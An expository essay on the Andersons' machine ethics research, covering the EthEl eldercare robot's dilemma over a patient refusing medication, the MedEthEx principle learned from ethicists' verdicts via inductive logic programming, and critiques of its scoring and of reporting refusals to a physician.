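# The EthEl eldercare robot dilemma: when a patient refuses medication

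## The dilemma and the duties in conflict

Machine ethics is the study of how machines ought to behave toward people, and the EthEl dilemma is one of its early worked examples. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson devised it in the 2000s for a prototype eldercare system, EthEl (from "ethical eldercare"). The robot reminds a patient to take a medication, and the patient refuses. The robot can then keep reminding the patient, report the refusal to an overseer (usually a physician), or accept the refusal.

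Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, sketch a robot's day in an assisted-living facility. The robot goes around the room offering to get residents a drink or take a message to a neighbour. At 10 a.m. one resident's medication falls due, and bringing it to him takes precedence over the other errands. The rest of the day goes smoothly in the sketch, but a dilemma arises if he refuses the medication. The Andersons assume that the patient is an adult and competent, meaning that others judge him able to make decisions about his own treatment. The robot does not have the option of forcing him to take it.

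When the medication is due, EthEl must decide whether to remind the patient now or wait. If he dismisses a reminder, it must also decide whether to notify the overseer.

If EthEl holds off on reminding a patient who has simply forgotten his medication, he may go without a drug he needs. The harm depends on the drug. He loses some comfort if it only eases the symptoms of a passing virus, but he may die if it is an antibiotic for a dangerous infection. A first reminder bothers him little, but frequent reminders become nagging, and the Andersons count reminding too often as a violation of his autonomy.

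Notifying a physician is a more serious step because it involves another person. The patient has made a decision about his own body, and the physician hears of it from a machine, perhaps before the patient would have chosen to mention it. But if the robot never notifies anyone, nobody who could talk to him knows that he has stopped taking the drug.

Even a very simple reminder robot can get this wrong. In Moral Machines' blog post *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008), Michael Anderson described a video of one shown at a meeting on AI in eldercare. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks her to show it the empty pill box, and then lectures her on how important the medication is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. Anderson admitted that the video has little back story, but he wrote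 that if she is a competent adult, the robot's conduct is paternalistic and the relative's watching seems to violate her privacy.

Other versions of the problem also involve privacy. Draper, Sorell and colleagues gave focus groups a scenario about a man called Louis who does not want anyone alerted to his falls. A survey on Robohub, a robotics website, used nearly the same scenario as the Andersons, in which a woman called Annie refuses her medication. Respondents say which robot actions are permissible at various levels of risk to her health, given her right to privacy and autonomy. The Andersons' scheme does not list privacy separately, so any privacy a patient loses when the robot notifies someone must be counted under respect for autonomy or left out.

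### Duties that can give way

The Andersons describe these costs in terms they took from W. D. Ross, the Scottish philosopher who published *The Right and the Good* in 1930. Ross held that people have several basic duties and that none of them is absolute. Each is a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger obligation overrides it in the case at hand. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, list the seven that Ross suggested:

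- fidelity: keep promises and agreements
- reparation: make amends for wrongs done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights
- beneficence: bring about the most good
- nonmaleficence: cause the least harm
- self-improvement: develop one's own abilities

*How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, by Anderson and Anderson, gives an everyday example of a conflict between these duties. Someone has promised to clean out the overflowing gutters on their elderly parents' house today. A friend whose car has broken down some distance away calls and mentions that they owe her a favour. Fidelity supports cleaning the gutters, gratitude supports helping the friend, and beneficence supports both.

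For medicine, the Andersons used a shorter list, the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Beneficence (here, the duty to promote the patient's welfare), nonmaleficence and justice come from Ross. Beauchamp and Childress added respect for autonomy, the duty not to interfere with a patient's own decisions about care, which reflects medicine's move away from paternalism toward a more active role for patients. Four duties are easier to handle than seven, and the Andersons also thought that ethicists agree more in biomedicine than in other applied fields. Justice does not apply to the medication case because it concerns the fair distribution of health services and burdens, and the case involves only one patient's medication.

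The Andersons use nonmaleficence broadly, so that an agent violates it by letting a harm happen that it could have prevented. A robot can therefore violate the duty just by accepting a refusal, although most people would say that the illness harms the patient who skips his pill and the robot merely fails to stop it. The Andersons also follow Ross in treating harm as weightier than a missed benefit. That ranking is plausible when harming means doing something to a person, but once harm includes failing to prevent something, it is harder to distinguish from a lost benefit. In one of their medical examples, a cancer patient turns down treatment that would give him a few more months. They count his dying sooner as a harm and the longer life he forgoes as a lost benefit, which seems to count the same months twice.

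Ross's theory has a larger gap, which drew the Andersons to the problem. When duties conflict, Ross advises using intuition, which a robot doesn't have. The Andersons thought this advice was inadequate for people too, because people may have no intuition about a case, may disagree, and tend to favour whichever duty lets them do what they already wanted to do. Susan Anderson said in UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010) that the theory never caught on widely because it lacks a decision principle.

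Anderson and colleagues argue that a theory of right action should be consistent, complete, practical to follow, and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and that Ross's theory can fail on all four counts. In the 10 a.m. refusal, for example, beneficence favours another reminder and respect for autonomy opposes it, so on their reading the same reminder is both right and wrong. This charge of inconsistency seems overstated, because a duty that can be overridden doesn't imply that the reminder is right all things considered. But the theory does leave the case undecided, so a machine can't use it to choose an action.

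A single scale of value would close the gap, and the Andersons tried one first. Their program Jeremy implemented hedonistic act utilitarianism, Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone it affects. For each action and each person affected, the user gives a rough estimate of the pleasure or displeasure, which the program turns into a number from 2 to –2, and of how likely it is, which becomes 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Then

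net pleasure of an action = sum over all persons of (pleasure × likelihood)

and the action with the highest total wins. Ties count as equally right. Machines are well suited to this. They do the sums where people guess, and they can be impartial.

Jeremy failed because its answers can conflict with intuition. Adding up pleasures can justify violating one person's rights if enough other people gain, as in the standard example of killing one person to save five. The medication case raises a milder version of this problem, since the resident's right to refuse isn't counted separately and matters only to the extent that another reminder would displease him. The Andersons still use Jeremy's measures of an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected to estimate how far an action satisfies or violates a duty.

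The Andersons also rejected a fixed ranking of duties. The best-known such ranking is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor points out that a robot that took this law literally might interfere with many of our plans, since plans usually carry some risk of harm. Skipping a pill is such a plan, so a robot bound by the first law could hardly ever allow it. In *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview (Anderson, Anderson et al., 2021), Susan Anderson objects to any hierarchy with one duty permanently on top. The Andersons wanted Ross's plurality of duties with an added procedure for resolving conflicts, which they had a machine learn from ethicists' judgments about particular cases.

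### Competent patients and fully autonomous decisions

This would matter much less if a competent adult's refusal were always final. The robot could remind him once and leave if he refused. The Andersons think some refusals by competent adults are open to challenge, because they distinguish between the patient and the decision.

Full autonomy is judged for each decision, so even a competent patient can make a decision that is not fully autonomous. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient makes it intentionally, sufficiently understands his condition and what is likely to happen without treatment, and is sufficiently free of outside and inner constraints. Outside constraints include pressure from other people and a lack of money. Inner constraints are pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that will probably change with time. How much freedom is sufficient is a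 matter of judgment, since many people who need a drug are in some pain or a little afraid.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a patient who refuses a medication because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. Nobody doubts that he is competent, but his decision is not fully autonomous because it is based on false information. By contrast, a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication is making a fully autonomous decision. A health-care worker has to respect that decision, even if the patient will probably die, because it concerns his own body.

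A refusal based on a rumour looks the same from the outside as one based on religious conviction. A physician can ask the patient why, but a robot that registers only the word "no" cannot tell the two apart. Under the Andersons' own definitions, they are different situations that may call for different responses.

### Advising and acting

The Andersons first worked on the version of this dilemma that doctors face. A health-care worker has recommended a treatment, her competent adult patient has rejected it, and she must either accept his decision or try again to change his mind. MedEthEx, the program they built for this dilemma, asks the user questions about the case and recommends an action, and the user decides whether to follow it.

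Anderson and colleagues had practical reasons for starting with an adviser. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited set of situations, and the public will probably accept it more easily than a machine that acts on its own. The user can supply the facts of the case, which a machine would struggle to gather, and a human can decide the hard cases, where ethicists disagree. EthEl lacks much of this protection. In its version of the dilemma, notifying the overseer replaces trying again, and no one reviews the program's decision before the email goes to the physician.

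Moor calls a machine of this type an explicit ethical agent and distinguishes it from three other kinds. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance and gives out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor writes that such machines act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The Andersons aim to build explicit agents and do not claim to have built a full one.

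On this scheme, a pill box that beeps at ten o'clock is an implicit agent at most. The Andersons hold that EthEl meets the definition of an explicit agent, if only minimally and in one narrow domain. That seems fair, though EthEl is a borderline case. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents can be one of degree, and EthEl's principle is fixed at the design stage and covers only one type of situation. But the principle applies to cases that no programmer worked through in advance, and the robot can cite it when a patient asks why it told his doctor about the refused medication.

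Moor points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what a person should have for her next meal, and she could still justifiably want to decide for herself. The same caution applies to a patient who refuses medication. Showing that EthEl reaches the right answer does not settle whether the decision should be left to it.

The Andersons went from building an adviser to programming a robot in about five years. They published a first paper on machine ethics with the computer scientist Chris Armen in 2004, and helped to organise the first international symposium on the subject in 2005. MedEthEx dates from 2005 and 2006, and EthEl appeared in print in 2007. Anderson and Anderson (2008), in *ETHEL*, presented EthEl at the eldercare symposium in Arlington, Virginia, where the pill-box video was also shown. In 2010 they put the principle into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot from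 the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and called it the first robot to act on an ethical principle. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, went further, describing a dialogue with ethicists from which a machine would learn the duties themselves as well as the principle for weighing them. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the approach to both a simulated robot and a real one.

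## The Andersons' answer: a principle learned from ethicists' judgments

Ross left it to each person's intuition to resolve conflicts between duties. The Andersons also start from intuition, but they use only ethicists' verdicts on particular cases where ethicists agree. They argue that these verdicts imply a rule, even if nobody has stated it. A machine can extract the rule and apply it to cases that no ethicist has considered.

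This approach is modelled on reflective equilibrium, a procedure that the American philosopher John Rawls outlined in 1951. A person generalises from firm intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, and revises it until it fits. In Rawls's later version, a well-supported principle can also lead someone to give up an intuition about a case. In the Andersons' version, only the principle can change, in response to ethicists' verdicts on new cases. Anderson and colleagues accept that the machine can therefore learn a principle only as far as the experts agree.

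The Andersons tested the idea with MedEthEx, an advisory program for the doctor's version of the dilemma, in which she must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept his refusal as final. Medicine suited the test partly because ethicists can endorse its goal, the patient's health. A lawyer's goal may be to get a guilty client acquitted, in which case ethics only limits what the lawyer may do to achieve it.

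### Scoring the two actions

A doctor who consults MedEthEx doesn't have to enter numbers. The program asks her about the patient, and each duty has its own chain of questions that ends in a score, from –2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Both actions get a score on each duty. For this dilemma, Anderson and colleagues define the scores as follows:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
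|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | this action will probably prevent severe harm | this action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | the worker follows the patient's wishes and believes his decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | this action will probably prevent some harm | this action will probably improve it somewhat | the worker follows his wishes but believes his decision is not fully autonomous |
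| 0 | this action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | neither action will probably improve it | does not occur |
| –1 | this action will probably cause some preventable harm | the other action would probably have improved it somewhat | the worker tries again to change his mind |
| –2 | this action will probably cause severe preventable harm | the other action would probably have improved it significantly | does not occur |

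Respect for autonomy is never given a 0 because the dilemma always involves it, and never a –2 because nobody will force the treatment on the patient.

Anderson and Anderson work through a mild version of the religious refusal, in which the antibiotic would probably prevent some complications, none of them likely to be severe. In the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, accepting the patient's decision scores –1, –1, +2, and trying again scores +1, +1, –1. The program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting, which gives duty differences of –2, –2, +3. Nonmaleficence and beneficence therefore favour trying again, while autonomy favours accepting his decision.

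Each action prevents whatever harm the other allows, and the same goes for benefits, so the two actions' scores on each of those duties always differ by 0, 2 or 4. Trying again scores –1 on autonomy whatever the patient's reasons are. Accepting his decision scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. The difference on autonomy is therefore 3 if he refuses out of religious conviction and 2 if he refuses because of a false rumour.

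### Learning from four cases

The program has to learn a relation that the Andersons call supersedes(A1, A2), which is true when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. They used inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples marked true or false. They chose it because they did not know in advance how the duties relate to each other, for instance whether they form an order, and they thought that fixed weights could not capture these relations. Logical rules also let a computer check that the principle is consistent.

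Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases. Two are the religious refusal of an antibiotic, in the version where refusing is deadly, and the refusal of a drug for viral symptoms because of a false rumour. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, despite clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. In the last, a patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him, his career and social life have suffered, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor believes he is refusing because he is depressed.

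| Training case | Try again | Accept | Correct action | Duty differences in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic | +2, +2, –1 | –2, –2, +2 | Accept | –4, –4, +3 |
| 2. Rumour about a drug for mild symptoms | 0, +1, –1 | 0, –1, +1 | Accept | 0, –2, +2 |
| 3. Denial of cancer | +1, +1, –1 | –1, –1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, –2 |
| 4. Facial growth | 0, +2, –1 | 0, –2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, –2 |

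Swapping the two actions in each case also gives a negative example, with the sign of every difference reversed. If accepting supersedes trying again in case 1, then trying again does not supersede accepting.

Learning starts from the most general rule possible, that every action supersedes every other. This rule covers all the positive examples, but it covers all the negative ones too. As the cases come in, the program adds clauses and tightens them until together they cover every positive example and no negative one. Each clause sets a minimum for each of the three duty differences. An action wins if its differences meet all three minimums of at least one clause. MedEthEx ended up with four:

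| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –4 | –4 | 3 |
| 2 | –1 | –3 | –1 |
| 3 | 1 | –4 | –2 |
| 4 | –4 | 3 | –2 |

A minimum of –4 excludes nothing, since no difference can be lower. Every other minimum is one higher than a value in a negative example, which it therefore excludes. For instance, Clause 2 has to cover the rumour case. Reversing the cancer case gives –2, –2, +2, which the clause excludes by requiring at least –1 on nonmaleficence. Reversing the facial growth case gives 0, –4, +2, so the minimum on beneficence is –3. Reversing the rumour case gives 0, +2, –2, so the minimum on autonomy is –1.

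A conference paper on MedEthEx, also from 2006, used five training cases and arrived at the same principle.

### The eighteen possible cases

A refusal can be fully autonomous or not, the harm at stake can be nil, moderate or severe, and so can the loss of benefit. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. In the nine with a fully autonomous refusal, accepting it has a difference of 3 on autonomy, which satisfies clause 1 however much harm or loss of benefit the patient faces. Within this dilemma, then, nothing outweighs a fully autonomous refusal, although the Andersons wanted duties that can outweigh one another.

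The nine refusals that are not fully autonomous come out like this:

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

So the doctor should accept 11 of the 18 refusals and challenge 7. She should try again only when the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. The clauses support exactly one action in every case, so in this small domain the principle has the consistency and completeness that the Andersons found lacking in Ross's theory.

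The Andersons also report that the principle gives the ethicists' answer in all 14 cases outside the training set. They believe nobody had stated it before, and offer it as evidence that machine learning can find new and useful principles in ethics. They add that it supports Ross's view that harm matters more than a missed benefit, since any harm justifies challenging the patient's decision, but a loss of benefit must be large to justify it.

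The program's 14 right answers from four examples are less impressive than they sound, because 12 of them follow from the training verdicts by ordinary reasoning. If a doctor should accept a religious refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept the other eight fully autonomous refusals, which risk less. If she should accept the rumour-based refusal when the patient loses a small benefit, she should accept it when he loses none. And if the cancer patient's refusal justifies another attempt, so do the three refusals in which at least as much harm and as much benefit are at stake. In the other two cases, the program had to go beyond the training verdicts. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and brings some or severe harm, but the patient loses no benefit.

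The support for Ross depends on one of these two. Suppose a rival rule gave harm and lost benefit equal weight, scoring each 0, 1 or 2 and challenging a refusal that isn't fully autonomous whenever the total is at least 2. This rule fits all four training cases and differs from the learned principle in only one case out of 18, the refusal that brings some harm and no loss of benefit. MedEthEx recommends trying again there because its learning method favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The ethicists gave the same answer, which is evidence for Ross's ranking, but that evidence comes from their verdict, and the machine contributed little to it.

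### Whose verdicts?

The correct answers came from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock in *Deciding for Others* (1989), and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. The Andersons have acknowledged that they assumed this consensus. Strictly, then, the 14 matches show that the principle reproduces the opinions of three people.

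Later work provides little further check. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, tested a different program on the same kind of cases, and it too reached the expected answers, but they also took those answers from Buchanan and Brock. In one case, the patient again refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, but his reason is an irrational fear of medication instead of a religious belief, perhaps because a relative happened to die soon after taking some. Here the expected answer is that the doctor should try again. Most people would probably agree with this verdict and the one on the religious refusal, and the same may be true of many of the 18 cases, but that is a guess about what a survey would find.

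Bioethicists disagree about a central part of Buchanan and Brock's account, the claim that the standard of competence should rise with the risk, so that refusing a life-saving treatment takes more competence than agreeing to it. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, hold that a patient who is competent to consent to a treatment must also be competent to refuse it. The disagreement matters for the scoring, though it doesn't overturn the Andersons' verdicts, since they stipulate that the patient is competent and neither action overrides him. If a doctor demands more understanding when more is at stake, she may score the same reasons for refusing +2 on autonomy for a mild drug and +1 for a vital one. The harm then counts twice, once under its own duty and once in the autonomy score.

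Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on intuition at all. They write that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments show morally irrelevant features of a situation can sway people's intuitions. They also doubt that professional ethicists do better. They admit their evidence for this is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't study their intuitions about cases. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson defends the experts, arguing that people who have spent their careers on a subject probably have more insight into it, and that everyday moral judgment is partial and inconsistent. A learned rule does at least treat like cases alike, but it will also consistently apply any bias in the verdicts it was trained on.

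One objection is that ethicists may not agree. Anderson and Anderson answer that most ethicists reject relativism, and that people who stress disagreement tend to pick unresolved issues such as abortion and overlook settled ones such as slavery. They think breaking a disputed case down into duties and degrees may resolve the dispute, or at least show exactly where the two sides differ. Where no consensus exists, they would not let a machine act, even if that means giving up some uses people would like.

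Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is itself a choice. This is a good objection when a robot is already at work in a patient's room, because if it does nothing, the refusal stands. It is weaker against the Andersons' proposal, which concerns where to put machines. A care home can leave the disputed medications to a nurse, but someone would have to identify those medications in advance, and the dispute may depend on the patient's reasons, which nobody knows until he refuses.

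### Judgments hidden in the scores

Hooker and Kim quote the Andersons' later statement that they used ethicists' intuitions both to score how far each action satisfies or violates a duty and to judge which action is preferable. People therefore make many of the moral judgments before the program learns anything. Changing a single score by one step reverses the recommendation in any of the four training cases.

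The Andersons score the virus patient's refusal as a small loss of benefit and no harm, but a doctor could just as reasonably count a week of avoidable symptoms as some harm. His profile would then be identical to the cancer patient's, and MedEthEx would recommend trying again. The Andersons count the cancer patient's lost months twice, as a harm and as a lost benefit. If the doctor counts them only once, as a modest lost benefit, his profile becomes that of the rumour case, and she should accept the refusal. The man with the facial growth scores 0 for harm despite his depression, so the recommendation to try again depends entirely on rating the benefit of surgery as large. If a doctor thinks the religious patient's beliefs will probably change with time, she will give his decision +1 instead of +2 and should challenge it.

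Trying again also scores +1 for preventing harm to the cancer patient, as if another conversation would work, although the patient has already ignored clear evidence and may well ignore it again. MedEthEx has no separate variable for the chance that the patient still refuses, whereas Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, multiplied each effect by its likelihood.

Some critics think the design is too simple. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, propose to model moral decisions in LIDA, a computer model of human cognition. They call the existing experimental systems "rudimentary" and unable to accommodate the complexity of human decision making. Pontier and Hoorn later reported this as a criticism of the Andersons' model, but the original remark also covers systems by Bruce McLaren and Marcello Guarini. A more specific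 worry is that a machine applying any such theory needs a great deal of knowledge about human psychology and the effects of actions, and has trouble telling whether it has enough information. Recognising that a patient refuses surgery out of depression, for example, takes knowledge that MedEthEx gets from the doctor.

"Rudimentary" seems a fair description of MedEthEx, but the Andersons did not claim to model human decision making, and LIDA's moral reasoning was itself only a proposal. In the interview by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson says that for the foreseeable future autonomous systems will work in particular domains, where only a limited number of ethically relevant features come up. She also says that, until recently, she and Michael Anderson opposed letting machines act on their own in life-and-death decisions, because people disagree too much about them. As an adviser, MedEthEx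 could stay within that limit even though its first training case ends in the patient's probable death, but a robot acting on the same principle would exceed it if it handled the same antibiotic.

The Andersons' other reply is that new cases can correct the principle. If ethicists reject one of its answers, the program revises the clause responsible. When two cases have the same profile but ethicists give different answers, Anderson and Anderson say that either the profiles leave out a relevant feature, in which case the system may need another duty, or the scale is too coarse. For example, an ethicist might press a patient who is about to lose several months of life, but not one who faces a week of sore throat, even though both scored –1 for harm. The scale would then need more steps. In 2011, Anderson and Anderson described a dialogue with ethicists that extends this approach to learning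 the duties themselves. This dialogue can fix a bad scale, but only after someone compares the two patients and notices that they got the same score.

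## From adviser to robot: when EthEl reminds and when it notifies

MedEthEx gets its scores from a doctor who has talked to the patient. EthEl has to work out the scores itself and keep updating them, because the harm from a missed dose can grow while the robot waits.

The Andersons reused the principle that MedEthEx had learned, but replaced "try again" with "notify" and "accept the patient's decision" with "do not notify". They regard the two dilemmas as analogous because both involve the same three duties. Medication reminder systems already existed in 2007, and some used information about a person's situation to make their reminders more natural. The Andersons objected that these systems took no account of ethical duties to the patient.

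### How the scores change with time

The overseer enters five things about a drug:

- the time at which the patient should take it
- the most harm that could occur if he doesn't take it (for example none, some or considerable)
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the most good he can expect from taking it
- how many hours it would take for him to lose that benefit

EthEl uses these entries to calculate how fast the scores for harm and benefit change. As time passes, it raises the scores for reminding and lowers those for not reminding. Once the patient disregards a reminder, EthEl does the same for notifying and not notifying. It reminds the patient when the principle favours reminding over not reminding, and emails the overseer when the principle favours notifying over not notifying.

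The Andersons' 2007 and 2010 accounts give no formula for this, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a patient refuses a drug at 10 a.m., and the harm from missing it rises in a straight line to the maximum of 2 over 8 hours. After t hours the harm is 2 × t/8, or t/4. Notifying then scores +t/4 on nonmaleficence and not notifying scores –t/4, so

duty difference in favour of notifying = t/4 – (–t/4) = t/2

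| Time | Notify | Don't notify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 a.m. | +0.25 | –0.25 | 0.5 |
| Noon | +0.5 | –0.5 | 1 |
| 2 p.m. | +1 | –1 | 2 |
| 6 p.m. | +2 | –2 | 4 |

Suppose also that notifying has a difference of –2 on autonomy, the same as when a doctor challenges a refusal that isn't fully autonomous. Clause 3 of the learned principle then supports notifying once the difference on nonmaleficence reaches 1, which happens at noon. (At exactly noon, clause 2 also still supports not notifying. Such a tie never arose in MedEthEx, where the difference was always 0, 2 or 4.) If EthEl used only whole-number scores, as MedEthEx does, the email would go out at 2 p.m. If the full harm took 2 hours instead of 8, notifying would become preferable at 10:30. None of the five entries covers how soon the overseer reads the email, which could matter a lot for a drug like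 that.

If a drug only makes the patient a little more comfortable, with a maximum benefit of 1 and no harm, the difference on beneficence never exceeds 2. Clause 4 requires 3, so EthEl never notifies anyone, however long he goes without the drug. This agrees with one of the Andersons' own cases, quoted by Hooker and Kim, in which a patient refuses a drug that would make him more comfortable and the correct answer is not to notify. If the benefit is large and he loses it over 8 hours, the difference reaches 3 at 4 p.m., so EthEl sends the email four hours later than it would for an equally large harm.

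The same arithmetic does not work for a first reminder. If a reminder reduced autonomy as much as an email does, EthEl would never remind anyone to take the comfort drug. If it reduced autonomy less, with a difference of –1, clause 2 would support both reminding and waiting. The program learned its clauses from cases where the difference on autonomy was always 2 or 3, and the clauses don't distinguish between the two actions when the difference is smaller. EthEl presumably needs another rule for reminders, perhaps to give the first one at the prescribed time.

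The overseer's entries strongly affect how often EthEl notifies her. If she enters "some" harm for the comfort drug instead of "none", EthEl will eventually report every refusal of it, which a cautious doctor might well prefer. The patient makes no entries, and Misselhorn (2019) objects in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* that the Andersons' system does not account for the needs and moral values of the person it cares for.

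### The reason for the refusal

The most serious gap in the five entries is that none of them covers why the patient refuses. MedEthEx asks the doctor about this, and her answer determines whether accepting the refusal scores +2 or +1 on autonomy. Without that information, EthEl has to give every refusal the same score. If notifying scores –1, as trying again does, there are two possibilities:

| Letting the refusal stand | Notifying | Difference for notifying | Result |
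|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | –1 | –3 | EthEl never notifies |
| +1 | –1 | –2 | EthEl notifies when there is enough harm or a large enough loss of benefit |

The lowest minimum on autonomy in any of the four clauses is –2, so a difference of –3 rules out any notification, even if the patient will die without the drug. Hooker and Kim score autonomy in the comfort case as +2 for not notifying and –2 for notifying. That difference of –4 also rules out any notification, but they chose the numbers for illustration, so the numbers are not evidence of how EthEl scores autonomy.

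The 2007 and 2010 accounts don't give EthEl's autonomy scores either, so they don't settle the question, but the behaviour they describe suggests the second row of the table. Anderson and Anderson write that the robot notifies the overseer when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit, and the learned clauses would not allow it to notify with a difference of –3. If this inference is right, EthEl treats every refusal as less than fully autonomous. For the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of his religion, MedEthEx recommends accepting his decision, while EthEl would report it, although both use the same principle.

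The Andersons' wording of the principle also changed. In 2010 they wrote that a health-care robot should challenge a decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version omits the 2007 condition that the decision isn't fully autonomous. A doctor who followed the 2010 wording in the 18 possible cases would challenge 14 refusals instead of 7, including the religious refusal that MedEthEx learned from. The Andersons may only have shortened the principle for a general magazine, but the shorter wording fits a robot that can't tell one kind of refusal from another.

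A reasonable defence of such a robot is that wrongly reporting the religious patient subjects him to an unwelcome conversation with his doctor, while wrongly saying nothing about a patient who believes a false rumour may let him die. When the robot doesn't know which patient it is dealing with and serious harm is possible, it seems better to tell someone who can ask. This argument is weaker when the possible harm is small, and it does not justify reporting the same religious patient every day. A sixth entry, in which the doctor records that she has discussed the refusal and accepts it, would prevent these repeated reports.

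### Telling a third party

The defence just given presents notifying as a way to find out why the patient refused, whereas the Andersons' analogy presents it as a way to challenge him, like trying again. Notifying and trying again both keep his refusal from being final. But a doctor who tries again talks to the patient himself, and he can answer her or end the conversation. She already knows about the refusal, so she discloses nothing. The email tells someone else about it, perhaps without his knowledge, and nobody can take it back.

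These differences suggest that notifying should score lower on autonomy than trying again. But if notifying scored –2 instead of –1, the difference would be –3 even for a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, and under the learned clauses EthEl would never notify anyone.

Hooker and Kim argue instead that notifying does not in itself violate autonomy. On their account, an agent violates someone's autonomy by interfering with that person's plans of action. A patient may prefer that the supervisor not find out, but that preference is not a plan of action. He may plan not to tell the supervisor himself, and the robot's report doesn't interfere with that. They looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification of the Andersons' assumption and found only expert opinion. They accept that a report could violate his autonomy if it made him lose privileges he planned to use, unless he had given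 informed consent to that arrangement.

This account seems too permissive. A patient might plan to go without the drug for a few days and tell his doctor himself on Thursday, and an email on Monday would spoil that plan. It is also hard to explain on this account why a doctor would be wrong to try to persuade him a fifth time, since she isn't stopping him from doing anything. But Hooker and Kim are right that much depends on what happens after the report. A doctor who phones to ask how he is feeling intrudes much less than an institution that takes away his privileges.

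Notifying also comes before trying again. Once the doctor has read the email, she faces the original dilemma of whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. It may be reasonable to ask her to look into a refusal on weaker grounds than would justify pressing the patient. If so, the two decisions need different thresholds, and a principle learned from one can't simply be reused for the other.

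### Nao

The Andersons put the principle into a Nao robot in 2010. The robot could find a patient who needed a reminder, walk to him and bring him the medication. It could also talk with him in natural language and email the overseer. According to the robotics news site AZoRobotics, if the medication was essential, the robot might insist that the patient take it or report his resistance to the overseer. "Insist" is a strong word for a machine that can only remind, though repeated reminders might feel like insistence to the patient.

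The Andersons claim that Nao was, to their knowledge, the first robot to act on an ethical principle. That claim depends on the principle being explicit, since engineers had built safety rules into machines long before. It also rests on a demonstration in which the robot chose among only a few options. Their article reports no trial with patients, so it provides no evidence about whether residents would find the timing of the reminders acceptable.

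A full version of EthEl would need a more complicated principle than the four clauses from MedEthEx, which cover only three duties and a choice between two actions. In the Andersons' sketch of EthEl's day, the robot also has a duty to maintain itself. If a distressed resident asks for a nurse, that request takes precedence over ordinary errands. When its batteries run low and no other duties are pending, EthEl returns to the charger.

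### Learning the duties as well

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program for the dialogue with ethicists that the two had described in 2011. The program starts with no list of duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases, saying which action is right, which features of the situation matter and to what degree. The program infers a duty to maximise any feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise any feature that is present in the wrong action or absent from the right one.

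The Andersons use the example of a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead, so the car should not take control. Taking control and leaving the driver in control differ only in respect for his autonomy, so the program learns a rule about autonomy alone. In the second case, the driver weaves in and out of his lane on an empty road. The car should take over, so the program adds a clause about staying in lane. A third driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, which introduces two new features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. After six cases, the principle has five clauses. The program can trace each clause to the cases that produced it and cite those cases to justify an action.

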